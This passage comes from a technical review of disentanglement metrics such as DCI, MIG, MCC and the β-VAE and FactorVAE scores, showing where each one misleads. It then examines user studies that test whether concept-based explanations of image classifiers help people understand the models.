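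Do and Tran proposed a variant, JEMMIG, that corrects this by subtracting the gap from the joint entropy of the factor and its best dimension, H(z*, y). Lower scores are better. In the ideal representation, the joint entropy and the gap are both 1 bit, so the score is 0. For 2d + g, the joint entropy is 2 bits and the gap is still 1 bit, so the score is 1.

Researchers can calculate exact values like these only when every variable takes a few known values. For continuous dimensions, they have to estimate the information. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) does so by encoding 10,000 images and dividing the range of each dimension into 20 bins, but the number of bins can determine the result.

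The slightly mixed representation is an extreme example. Its dimension z₁ takes only the values −0.1, 0, 0.8 and 0.9. With twenty bins, each value falls in its own bin, so z₁ determines both factors, as does z₂, and the MIG is 0. With two bins, −0.1 and 0 would share one bin, and 0.8 and 0.9 the other. Then z₁ would contain information only about darkness and z₂ only about glow, and the MIG would be 1. Real representations are noisier and take many more values, so the number of bins will usually affect the score less.

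### Scores for identifiability

Researchers who prove that a method recovers the true factors mostly use scores other than DCI to check the result in practice. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine on R² and only two on DCI.

The MCC pairs each factor with a different dimension, choosing the pairs so that the correlations are as strong as possible overall. It then averages the absolute correlations:

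MCC = (1/K) max Σⱼ |corr(yⱼ, z_π(j))|,

where yⱼ is factor j, π(j) is the dimension paired with it, and the maximum is over all possible pairings. Ordinary correlation is 1 only for a straight-line relationship. Using the correlation of ranks instead allows any relationship that always rises or always falls.

After the 45° rotation, each factor has a correlation of 1/√2 with either dimension, so the MCC is about 0.71. D gives this representation 0, its score for the worst possible mixture of two factors. An MCC of 0.7 therefore indicates much worse disentanglement than readers might assume. For the slightly mixed representation, the MCC is 0.9/√(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99, while D was 0.53.

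R² measures how much of a factor's variation can be predicted from the whole representation:

R² = 1 − Var(y − ŷ)/Var(y),

where ŷ is the prediction of a regression on all the dimensions. It is much the same thing as informativeness. With a linear regression, R² is 1 for any invertible linear mixture of the factors, so it can't distinguish (d, g) from (d + g, d − g).

The right score depends on what a theorem guarantees. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses the MCC where its theory guarantees recovery of individual factors, and R² where it guarantees recovery only of the group of dimensions that contains them. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) likewise uses the MCC for single factors and R² for blocks of them.

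Eastwood and colleagues connect their scores to the same guarantees. If there are as many dimensions as factors and D, C and I all equal 1 with a linear probe, the representation is guaranteed to recover the factors up to permutation and rescaling. With a suitable nonlinear probe, recovery is guaranteed up to elementwise nonlinear changes. If only I and E equal 1, and the simplest probe is linear, recovery is guaranteed only up to an affine transformation. These results apply only to perfect scores, so they provide no guarantee for a D of 0.6.

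### Four representations compared

The table shows the results for darkness and glow. D and C are calculated assuming a linear probe that divides importance equally between copies, and the MIG is calculated with 20 bins.

| Score | (d, g) | Slightly mixed | Rotated by 45° | (d, d, g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE and FactorVAE scores | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (chance) | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.68 |
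| I and R² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1 |

Only the ideal representation gets a perfect score on every metric. The slightly mixed one scores anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the metric, although a user would probably have little trouble with it, because images with a high z₁ are dark and the glow makes only a small difference. The duplicated representation might be more confusing, since an explanation would list darkness twice, yet its D and MCC scores are both perfect. Someone who reports a single score has in effect decided which of these defects matter, and none of the formulas includes anything about the user.

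### The need for known factors

All these scores compare a representation with a table that lists the true value of every factor for every input. MPI3D-Real has such a table even though it consists of real photographs, but it is an unusual dataset. It contains 1,036,800 photographs, one for every combination of six colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three backgrounds and 40 positions for each of two joints.

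Applying DCI and the MCC to language models also requires knowing the true factors behind the text. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore used a grammar to generate more than 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They note that this requirement limits which tasks researchers can study, and that their sentences are much less varied than ordinary text.

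For many things people want explained, nobody could list all the relevant properties. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of a speaker's voice. Pitch and speaking rate are easy to measure, but even speech experts don't know every property that makes a voice recognisable.

Researchers can compute a score from a partial list of factors, but the score then covers only those factors. Chen and colleagues left out shape when scoring models on dSprites and identity when scoring them on a dataset of 3D faces, treating both as noise. Because a dimension may also respond to an unlisted factor, Do and Tran consider DCI suitable only for toy datasets whose factors are all known. Suppose the list omits whether a streetlamp is visible, and let s be 1 if one is visible and 0 otherwise. A dimension equal to 2d + s still determines darkness exactly and matters for no other listed factor, so its D is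 1. But the pictures with the highest values would all be dark scenes with streetlamps, so a user might reasonably name the dimension after the lamps.

Kim and Mnih wrote in 2018 that looking at traversals was the only viable way to assess disentanglement when the factors were unknown. Do and Tran have since proposed scores that don't require known factors. One of them, WSEPIN, measures how much information about the input each dimension carries that the others do not, and gives more weight to the more informative dimensions. This can expose duplicate dimensions and noise, but it can't identify the right axes, since two independent Gaussian factors of equal variance would get the same score as their 45° rotation. Someone would still have to look at the images to tell whether either pair of dimensions means anything.

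## Where the scores mislead and disagree

The argument's second premise was that disentanglement scores measure how disentangled a representation is. If they do, a score should be low for an entangled representation, high for a disentangled one, and unchanged when only the data change.

### Early doubts

In the first large comparison, Locatello and colleagues applied six scores to their thousands of models. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) summarises the result as good agreement among five of the scores. However, each model had only about ten dimensions, and agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right, since they may all reward the same irrelevant property.

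Smaller studies from the same period were less encouraging. Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019), in *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, trained six kinds of variational autoencoder on computer-generated pictures of a robotic arm. One of them, DIP-VAE-II, came last on four of the five scores they used but second on the FactorVAE score. Its traversals looked promising to them, and it left fewer dimensions unused than any other method. None of the six looked truly disentangled to them, including the one with the highest total. They tried few training settings and judged the traversals by eye, so this is weak evidence about the methods, but the disagreement among the scores doesn't depend on those visual judgments.

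Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021), in *β-VAE Reproducibility*, tried to repeat the original β-VAE experiment on dSprites. The original paper had reported a score of 99.23% on four of the five factors, after discarding the worst half of its training runs. Fil and colleagues at first got an average of 89%, the same as for the much simpler PCA. With a different type of network, their models often came close to 100%. Yet in traversals from models with nearly perfect scores, generally only two of the five dimensions had learned a factor well, and even those two might have been entangled. (Again, the researchers made this judgement themselves.)

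Fil and colleagues suspected the flaw Kim and Mnih had found, which lets the classifier identify a missing factor by elimination. But elimination can hide only one missing factor, so it doesn't fully explain a case where three of five dimensions are poor.

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* points to another cause, which is that mixed dimensions can also get a perfect score. Its example for the β-VAE score has three factors and three dimensions. Each dimension copies one of two factors at random, and the score is 0.9967. Fixing the first factor makes the first and third dimensions vary less than the second, and fixing each of the other factors produces a different pattern. The classifier only needs to tell these patterns apart, so no dimension has to stay constant.

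The FactorVAE score has the same weakness. The paper's example uses these dimensions:

0.5y₁ + 0.4y₂ + 0.5y₃, 0.4y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.5y₃, 0.4y₁ + 0.4y₂ + 0.6y₃.

All three dimensions are thorough mixtures, yet the score is 1. Holding y₁ fixed removes 38% of the variance of the first dimension but only about 24% of the variance of the other two. The first dimension therefore varies least, and the procedure matches it with y₁. If the batches are large, a small difference in the weights is enough to produce this match.

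The paper describes one case where D, the disentanglement part of DCI, is too low and another where it is too high. In the first, there are 11 factors, and each dimension has an importance of 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten, which gives a D of only 0.6. Whether that is too low is debatable, since a fifth of the importance does belong to other factors. In the second, one of two dimensions captures its factor well and the other captures almost nothing, but D is 0.957 because the weak dimension has little weight in the average.

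The paper approves of only one of the five scores it examined, MIG, but it judges MIG by whether each factor is encoded in a single dimension. By that standard, the entangled representation (2d + g, noise) deserves its perfect score. Some disagreement among the scores is therefore legitimate, because they measure different properties.

### Testing scores on formulas

Trained networks are a poor test of a score because nobody knows exactly how entangled their representations are. Carbonneau and colleagues instead wrote representations as formulas, so they knew in advance how entangled each one was. Zhang and Sugiyama did the same with three factors, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The table gives some of their results.

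| Representation | β-VAE score | FactorVAE score | MIG | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Nonlinear mixture | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Reordered: (y₂, y₃, y₁) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every factor copied once | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the first two representations mix several factors in one dimension. The β-VAE score is high for both, and the FactorVAE score is high for the nonlinear mixture, while MIG and D are low for both.

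Zhang and Sugiyama classify the reordered representation as a failure because they decide in advance which dimension belongs to which factor. The order makes no difference to an explanation, so a score of 1 is correct. The FactorVAE score of 0 is puzzling because the usual procedure matches dimensions to factors from the data and should give 1. The MIG of 1 for copied factors is also odd, since the standard gap between two identical copies is 0. Zhang and Sugiyama probably implemented these two scores differently from the standard versions, so the two columns are weaker evidence about those versions.

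They also scored trained networks. An ordinary variational autoencoder trained on pictures of cars got 0.90 on the β-VAE score and 0.07 on D, so a researcher who reported only one score could call it either well disentangled or almost completely entangled, depending on which they chose. The two scores also ranked methods differently. Across four datasets, with four methods on each, the average correlation between their rankings was only 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

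Zhang and Sugiyama designed replacement scores which guarantee that a representation gets a perfect score for modularity only if it is modular. The guarantee does not cover imperfect scores. Of two versions that follow from the same definition, one based on variance gave random numbers a score of 0.78, and one based on the radius of the smallest enclosing sphere gave them 0.22. Trained networks are rarely perfect, so the guarantee doesn't apply to most of the scores that researchers report.

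### Four requirements

Joshi and colleagues carried out the most systematic test. They also constructed their encoders from formulas, so every failure they found comes from the score and not from training. Most experiments used five factors and 1,000 samples. They set four requirements:

- The score should not depend on how strongly the factors are correlated, as long as the encoder stays the same.
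- It should be 1 if the representation recovers every factor that can vary independently, and lower if one is missing.
- It should not change merely because the representation has more dimensions.
- It should be close to 0 if the representation is random noise.

No score met all four. These are their verdicts on the scores that matter most here:

| Score | Correlated factors | Missing factors | Extra dimensions | Noise |
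|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| R² | Passes | Partly passes | Fails | Passes |
| D | Partly passes | Partly passes | Fails | Partly passes |
| MIG | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly passes |

### Correlated factors

The MCC pairs each factor with a dimension and averages the correlations. Suppose the two dimensions mix darkness and glow as d + εg and g + εd, where ε, between 0 and 1, is the amount of mixing. Both factors have variance 1, and ρ is the correlation between them. Following the derivation by Joshi and colleagues, the correlation between either factor and its own dimension is

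(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ),

which is also the MCC. With ε = 0.5, it is 0.89 if the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 if ρ is 0.9. As ρ approaches 1, so does the MCC, although the encoder is exactly the same.

If dark pictures nearly always have a strong glow, then darkness, glow and any sum of the two rise and fall together, so a mixture correlates almost perfectly with both darkness and glow. The same happens as ρ approaches −1, because glow is then almost the negative of darkness and the mixture is close to 0.5d. In the experiments, an entangled encoder reached an MCC of 0.97.

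This failure matters for explanations because people most easily confuse factors that are correlated. A user who can't find many dark pictures without a glow is unlikely to notice that a dimension combines darkness and glow, and the score would not show it either.

MIG is wrong in the opposite direction. For a perfect encoder with at least five factors, it fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99. When the correlation is high, the dimension for glow also carries a lot of information about darkness, which narrows the gap between the best dimension and the second best.

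D was near zero for entangled encoders with ten factors. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative because the encoders lose no information. Their criticism is fair if a theorem promises recovery only up to a linear mixture, but a low score is correct for someone who wants to read the dimensions one at a time. The experiment varied the condition number, which measures how unevenly an encoder stretches the space. But the encoder also applied random rotations, which mix the factors thoroughly even without any stretching.

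D can fall below 1 even for a perfect encoder when one factor is a function of another. For example, if y₂ = y₁³, a flexible probe can predict either factor from either dimension, so it may spread the importance over both dimensions, which lowers D.

### Missing factors

To test the second requirement, Joshi and colleagues built encoders that kept some of ten factors perfectly and dropped the rest. The MCC was 1.0 even when only one factor was left, because their version of the score averages over matched pairs and a dropped factor has no pair. R² fell in proportion to the share of factors dropped, to about 0.5 when half of the independent factors were missing.

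Dropping a factor loses no information if the remaining factors determine it. When one factor was the cube of another, R² and D correctly stayed near 1 after it was removed. But when a factor depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance, the probe failed to find the relationship, and both scores fell even though no information had been lost.

Joshi and colleagues prove that when the factors are independent, D stays at 1 however many are missing, but in their experiment it falls steadily. The discrepancy probably comes from scaling. The proof relies on a missing factor having importances near zero, so that it drops out of the weighted average. But the usual procedure scales the importances for each factor to add up to 1, even if the probe can't predict that factor at all. Meaningless importances then count fully and pull D down. Two programs that both compute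 "DCI" could therefore give different scores to the same representation.

### More dimensions than factors

Ordinary networks have far more dimensions than there are factors. Joshi and colleagues simulated this with up to ten dimensions per factor. Every score they tested stayed stable when the extra dimensions were plain copies. But when each dimension was a different linear mixture of all the factors, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten, even though the representation was just as entangled.

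They do not explain the rise, but *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* had already described a probable cause. The probes used for DCI favour sparse solutions, which rely on only a few dimensions, and a larger representation offers more dimensions to choose from.

That can raise D. For example, suppose the representation contains each mixture of darkness (d) and glow (g) twice, as (d + g, d − g, d + g, d − g). A sparse probe needs only one copy of each mixture to recover a factor, so it may use the first two dimensions for darkness and the last two for glow. Each dimension then matters for only one factor and D is 1, although every dimension is an equal mixture of both. With random mixtures, D can also rise because the more mixtures there are, the more likely some are to be nearly pure. The probe tends to use those, and D gives almost no weight to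 the rest.

The same paper notes that extra dimensions lower MIG, because it becomes harder for one dimension to stand out from the others. For a large network, D is therefore likely to be too high and MIG too low. The paper proposes calculating D from mutual information instead of a probe's importances. This removes the selection, and for one network with 1,000 dimensions it cut the computing time from over 14 hours to under 20 seconds. But the result then depends on how good the estimate of mutual information is.

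The MCC can be too high or too low. Extra mixtures of the factors raise it, because it can pair each factor with the best match from a larger set. Spreading a factor over several dimensions lowers it. The MCC was about 0.85 when Joshi and colleagues encoded each factor as a sine and a cosine, and about 0.65 when they divided each factor among ten dimensions. Both representations were still modular, so D correctly stayed near 1.

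### Pure noise

For the last requirement, Joshi and colleagues replaced the representation with random numbers. They report an MCC of about 0.83 when there were half as many dimensions as samples, and about 0.95 when there were as many dimensions as samples.

The cause is selection again. In a sample of n inputs, two unrelated quantities have a chance correlation with a typical size of 1/√n. The MCC does not take a typical correlation, however. It looks for the best match for each factor among m dimensions, and the largest of m chance correlations is roughly

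√(2 log m / n).

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the ratio m/n determines the size of the error, and they call the MCC unreliable whenever this ratio is above 0.1. Their formula doesn't support this simple rule. With 500 dimensions and 1,000 samples, the ratio is 0.5, but the formula gives only 0.11. The predicted value they list beside 0.83 is 0.48, which corresponds to 10 dimensions and 20 samples. Even then, the largest of ten chance correlations averages only a little over 0.4, so the 0.83 probably comes from an even smaller sample.

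The number of samples therefore matters much more than the ratio. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model with 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred samples. With 400 samples, the formula predicts a score of about 0.2 for noise, which is too high to ignore but too low to be mistaken for success.

R² stayed near zero throughout because researchers test the regression on samples not used to fit it, and chance patterns don't carry over to them. D rose moderately when samples were scarce because its probe sometimes picked useless dimensions by chance.

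A network can also get a high FactorVAE score without any training. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* reports a score of 61.4 out of 100 on dSprites for a network with 1,000 dimensions and random initial weights. Many trained autoencoders with ten dimensions scored about the same. The untrained network's output is not quite noise, because it retains some information about the image. But with 1,000 dimensions, a few are likely to vary least when a particular factor is fixed, and those few are enough for a high score.

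### Using the scores within their limits

Joshi and colleagues hold that the scores, like any measuring instrument, work within a certain range. According to their checklist, the MCC, D and R² are all reliable if the factors are independent, there are as many dimensions as factors, and there are plenty of samples. Outside these conditions, they recommend using several scores and comparing them with those of a random encoder with the same numbers of dimensions, factors and samples. If the random encoder gets an MCC of 0.2, for example, a result of 0.25 means very little.

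This advice is sound, but comparing a network with a random encoder reveals only one kind of error. In a large sample, noise has an MCC near zero even if the factors are highly correlated, so the comparison would not reveal that an encoder scoring 0.97 is entangled. A better baseline for that purpose would be an encoder that deliberately mixes the factors. One could randomly rotate the known factors, spread them over as many dimensions as the network uses, and compute the score again. If the rotated version scores almost as well as the network, the network's score is no evidence of disentanglement.

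R² doesn't solve the problem either, although Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors. It is more dependable than the MCC, partly because it measures something different and less demanding. It doesn't distinguish separate factors from a linear mixture of them.

The reply holds for much of what researchers designed the scores to do. On a synthetic dataset with independent factors, D can still help rank training methods whose representations have similar, small numbers of dimensions. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only constructed encoders. They did not cover discrete factors, such as the shapes in dSprites, or encoders with random outputs, such as those of variational autoencoders. Researchers have yet to measure how often each failure occurs in trained networks.

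Checking whether a score is being used under conditions where it is reliable helps much less with the networks that people want explained. The check requires knowing the factors and how they are correlated, and nobody has that information for ordinary photographs. A classifier of knee x-rays has far more dimensions than there are clinical signs, and signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space are likely to occur together. A thoroughly entangled representation could then get a high MCC or a high D.

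## How human understanding of an explanation is measured

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. By this definition, interpretability depends on the reader as well as the model, but disentanglement scores don't measure the reader's understanding.

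### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of evaluation. In an application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task. For the knee x-rays, radiologists would grade arthritis with and without the explanation, and researchers would count how many of the model's mistakes the radiologists caught. This gives the most direct evidence that an explanation is useful, but it takes up experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend checking how much an explanation written by a person would help.

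A human-grounded evaluation replaces the real task with a simpler one that keeps its essential part. Lay people can usually do the simpler task, so researchers can recruit more participants for less money. However, success on the simpler task may not predict success on the real one.

A functionally-grounded evaluation, such as a disentanglement score, involves no people and uses a formal property as a substitute for the quality of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such substitutes most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, but also accept them when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical. By that standard, researchers need evidence that people understand disentangled representations better before using D or the MIG in place of a test with people.

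*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that only about 20% of projects evaluating explanations involve human subjects.

### What each measure captures

The table lists the main measures, with the night photograph as an example where it helps.

| Measure | What the person does | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Predicts the model's output, such as "jack-o'-lantern" for another night scene | The person can anticipate the model on similar inputs |
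| Statements about the model | Judges claims such as "darkness raises the jack-o'-lantern score" | The person's beliefs about the model are correct |
| Finding a bias | Works out which properties the model relies on, including ones it should not use | The person has noticed what could cause errors |
| Naming a concept | Gives a short name to a set of example images | The person sees a pattern in the examples |
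| Spotting the intruder | Picks out the image that does not belong to the concept | The person can tell the concept's examples from other images |
| Ratings and preferences | Scores explanations for clarity, or chooses between them | The person finds the explanation clear or appealing |

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two forms of simulatability. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out what would have to change to get a different one. For the night photograph, a good answer would be to make the scene brighter.

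Forward simulation is a weaker test when the model is accurate, because anyone who recognises a traffic light can predict that a good classifier will output "traffic light" without looking at the explanation. A test therefore needs some cases where the model is wrong, or a comparison group that doesn't see the explanation. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants first study images with explanations and the model's predictions, to learn to predict what the model will output. The session takes five to seven minutes.

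Doshi-Velez and Kim classify the intruder test as forward simulation too, because the person has to tell the model's true output from a corrupted version. They have in mind topic models, which sort words into themes and output lists of related words. When the test is instead applied to a concept inside an image classifier, a person who finds the intruder has worked out which images activate the concept, but not which class the classifier will choose.

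Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 user studies and separated subjective understanding, which people report in questionnaires, from objective understanding, which researchers measure by whether people's answers are correct. Explanations had positive effects on subjective understanding but mixed effects on objective understanding. The review treats trust, usability and the joint performance of people and AI as further outcomes. (For representations with a decoder there is also interactive reconstruction, in which people adjust the dimensions until the decoded image matches a target.)

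### Naming concepts and spotting intruders

In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) used three recognition tasks to test concepts that a network had discovered without labels. Their model, LCBM, detects which of its concepts are present in an image, then adds up their weighted contributions to each class. They compared it with BotCL, an earlier model of the same type. Seventy-two people, most in their twenties, each answered 18 questions, nine about each model.

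In the intruder task, participants saw five images and had to find the one that did not belong to the concept. In the completion task, they saw four images of a concept and had to choose another that belonged with them. The wrong options came from the same model's other concepts. In both tasks participants could answer "none", which always counted as wrong. In the naming task, they described a set of images in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern". De Santis and colleagues used a language model to convert these descriptions into lists of numbers, then calculated how similar different participants' descriptions were.

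LCBM did better than BotCL on all three tasks. Accuracy was up to 25% higher on the intruder task and up to 64% higher on the completion task, and name similarity was up to 0.35 higher. These are the largest differences on any dataset, so the typical advantage was smaller. Still, the results are good evidence that people recognise LCBM's concepts more easily than BotCL's.

The tasks don't fully measure people's understanding, even of the concepts themselves. In a sample intruder question, the odd image out was the only bird, but also the only animal with a black coat. People who thought the concept was "mammals" would answer correctly, as would people who thought it was "pale animals". The naming task can reveal these different interpretations, but only for the images participants see, which come from the seven that activate each concept most strongly. When LCBM correctly classified a picture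 of a turtle, its concept for trucks was also active. A person could name that concept "trucks" after looking at its strongest examples and still be wrong about what it responds to in other images.

None of the tasks tests whether participants can predict the model's output, and knowing the concepts' names would not be enough to do so. LCBM calculates each concept's weight from another list of 128 numbers, which changes with each image. De Santis and colleagues suggest that for a "vehicle" concept, this list could contain details such as colour and size. A participant who correctly names the concept "vehicle" therefore doesn't know how much it will count for or against a class in another image.

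### Ratings out of ten

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the explanations directly. In their method, a language model lists typical attributes of each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. A second model finds these attributes in photographs, and the method discards attributes that appear too rarely or cover too little of the object. It then looks for a direction in the classifier's representation for each remaining attribute.

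In a study by Elisha and colleagues, 58 participants rated sets of concepts from ten classes on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts fitted the class. Elisha and colleagues conclude that the concept sets are useful in practice for people who audit models. But they report no ratings for any other method, so we can't tell whether these averages are high, since people might give similar marks to any sensible list of words.

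The rating for fit also measures the wrong relationship. Participants judged whether the concepts suited the class, and a language model asked for typical attributes will naturally produce suitable ones. An explanation has to describe what the classifier uses, even if it doesn't suit the class. For the class "jack-o'-lantern", people would probably rate "carved face" high and "dark background" low, although darkness contributed to ResNet50's mistake. Elisha and colleagues checked by computer how strongly their concepts affect the classifier, but the ratings add nothing to that evidence.

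In a more demanding test from the same project, participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to match it to one of five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by examples. They also said which concepts they found recognisable. The comparison methods were ACE, which groups image segments, and MCD, another method for discovering concepts.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts judged recognisable |
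|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72% | 70% |
| ACE | 58% | 50% |
| MCD | 34% | 62% |

ConEx did best on both measures. People found more of MCD's concepts recognisable than ACE's, but matched far fewer of them correctly. The difference in recognisability was not statistically significant, so MCD's concepts may not have seemed clearer than ACE's, but they did not seem as bad as the matching results showed them to be.

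The percentages for matching are hard to interpret on their own because participants could choose up to three of the five options. If any set containing the right answer counted as correct, someone who always picked three options at random would score 60% on average.

### Peeky and Stretchy

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, criticise tests that only ask people to assign images to a concept, because such tests cannot measure what people have learned about the model. They tested whether participants could find out what a classifier relied on, and used artificial images so that the researchers knew the right answers.

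A program called Two4Two draws two kinds of abstract animal, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended, while the other is moved inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. The program can also vary the animal's colour from red to blue, its blocks from cubes to spheres, its posture and position, and the background colour.

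In a narrow middle range of leg positions, both animals were equally likely, so leg position didn't help to tell them apart. Sixt and colleagues made colour informative in this range by making Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue. Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones, but only where leg position already identified the animal. Background and posture were independent of the animal.

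They then trained a network, which classified 96.7% of new images correctly. The network might not use every bias in the data, so they measured the importance of each property directly by changing only that property in an image and recording how the network's output changed. The last column shows how much of the change in output can be explained by a straight-line relationship with the property.

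| Property changed | Predictions that flipped | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Legs, colour and shape therefore counted as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. This grouping depends on how "relevant" is defined, because bending the animal flipped almost as many predictions as changing the shape of its blocks, but in no consistent direction.

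In the main study, 240 people with academic degrees each saw one of three displays of 50 images:

- **Image grid.** Ten rows of ordinary images in five columns, sorted by the network's output from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy. This was the baseline, since it needs no explanation method at all.
- **Counterfactuals.** Each row showed one animal changing gradually as the network's output moved from one class to the other. The network was invertible, so a computer could turn altered representations back into images.
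- **Concepts.** Each row showed five images that strongly expressed a discovered concept, with the corresponding regions highlighted.

Participants watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then judged whether each of the five properties was relevant to the system, justified each answer in writing and earned a bonus for correct answers. Sixt and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. After they removed people who had copied their answers or seriously misunderstood the task, 192 participants remained. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 50%.

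| Display | All | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image grid | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 90.3 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

People who saw the plain grid did far better than those who saw concepts. (The paper's text gives 31.7% for concepts, but the five properties average 32.2%.) People who saw counterfactuals did not do significantly better overall than those who saw the grid, though the counterfactuals helped them find the effects of legs and colour.

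The concept group did worse than guessing on every property. More than half called the legs irrelevant, although leg position was by far the most important property, and about four in five called the background relevant. A habit of answering "relevant" cannot explain these results, because it would have raised the scores for legs, colour and shape. Sixt and colleagues excluded 21 of the 80 people in the concept group and only nine in the grid group, but this probably didn't cause the low scores either, because removing the most confused people should have raised the concept group's score.

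### Concepts, display or method

Sixt and colleagues had predicted that concepts would do worse than the grid, because highlighting cannot separate properties that occupy the same pixels. If an explanation highlights the whole animal, the reason could be its colour, shape or posture, and one participant complained about this. Others expected a relevant property to be highlighted completely and in every image, and one had looked for images with only the legs and spine highlighted but found none.

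The display was therefore at least part of the problem, but overlapping pixels do not explain why people got the background wrong more often than any other property. The background does not overlap with the animal, and an explanation that never highlighted it should have made its irrelevance obvious.

The concepts were also weakly correlated with the network's output. Sixt and colleagues split the activity of one layer into ten components and kept the five with the strongest correlations, but these were only 0.21 to 0.34, so the best component accounted for about 12% of the variation in the output. Someone who understood all five perfectly would still have known little about how the network classified animals. Sixt and colleagues did not measure how cleanly the components separated legs, colour and background, so the study doesn't show whether better disentanglement would have helped.

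The grid had an advantage unrelated to concepts, because it showed people how the network classified each image. The concept display did not sort its images by class, since the concepts were too weakly related to the output and Sixt and colleagues thought class labels would confuse people. The two groups therefore differed in whether they saw the network's outputs, as well as in whether they saw concepts.

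The study also tested only one method for finding concepts, on one layer of one network. Its results don't directly apply to a concept bottleneck model with a concept labelled "legs turned outwards", where participants could have read the most important property in the label.

An experiment could separate these causes by using the true properties as concepts and keeping the same highlighting. If people still failed, the display would be the cause. Another experiment could show the same concepts in different ways. *FaCT* (2025) reports a survey that did this for 200 concepts. Each concept appeared once with highlighted regions and once without, and no participant saw both versions. The 38 respondents first saw sample concepts with an explanation of why each was or wasn't interpretable. But they only judged whether the survey's concepts were interpretable, which doesn't require learning anything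 about the model.

People who saw counterfactuals for the same network answered 84.5% of the questions correctly, so the network was not the problem. The counterfactuals were also flawed, however, because the background changed very slightly along each row, and 12 people took this as a sign that the background mattered.

The result of Sixt and colleagues shows that a concept-based explanation can leave people with worse beliefs about a model than they would get from looking at its outputs, which only a test with a baseline could have revealed. The result provides little evidence about disentanglement, and it doesn't show that concept-based explanations are useless in general.

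### How many concepts people can use

An explanation can also fail because it is too long. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues note in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022) that existing methods use hundreds or even thousands of concepts. In one of their examples, the explanation for a classifier's label "bedroom" has 37 terms, beginning with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky.

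One study recruited 125 people online to test how the length of an explanation affects understanding. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each class. The 32-concept group had 50 people, and the others had 25 each.

In the concept groups, participants looked at a photograph and ticked the concepts they could see in it. The interface multiplied the ticks by the explanation's weights and showed the scores for four classes. Participants then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs where ticking the correct concepts would give the model's predicted class the highest score.

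| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model output predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed more of what was in the picture. But their predictions were no worse with 32 concepts than with 8, and hardly better than those of people who had only seen examples. The standard deviations for prediction were between 22 and 30 percentage points, so with groups of this size, a difference of five points could easily be due to chance.

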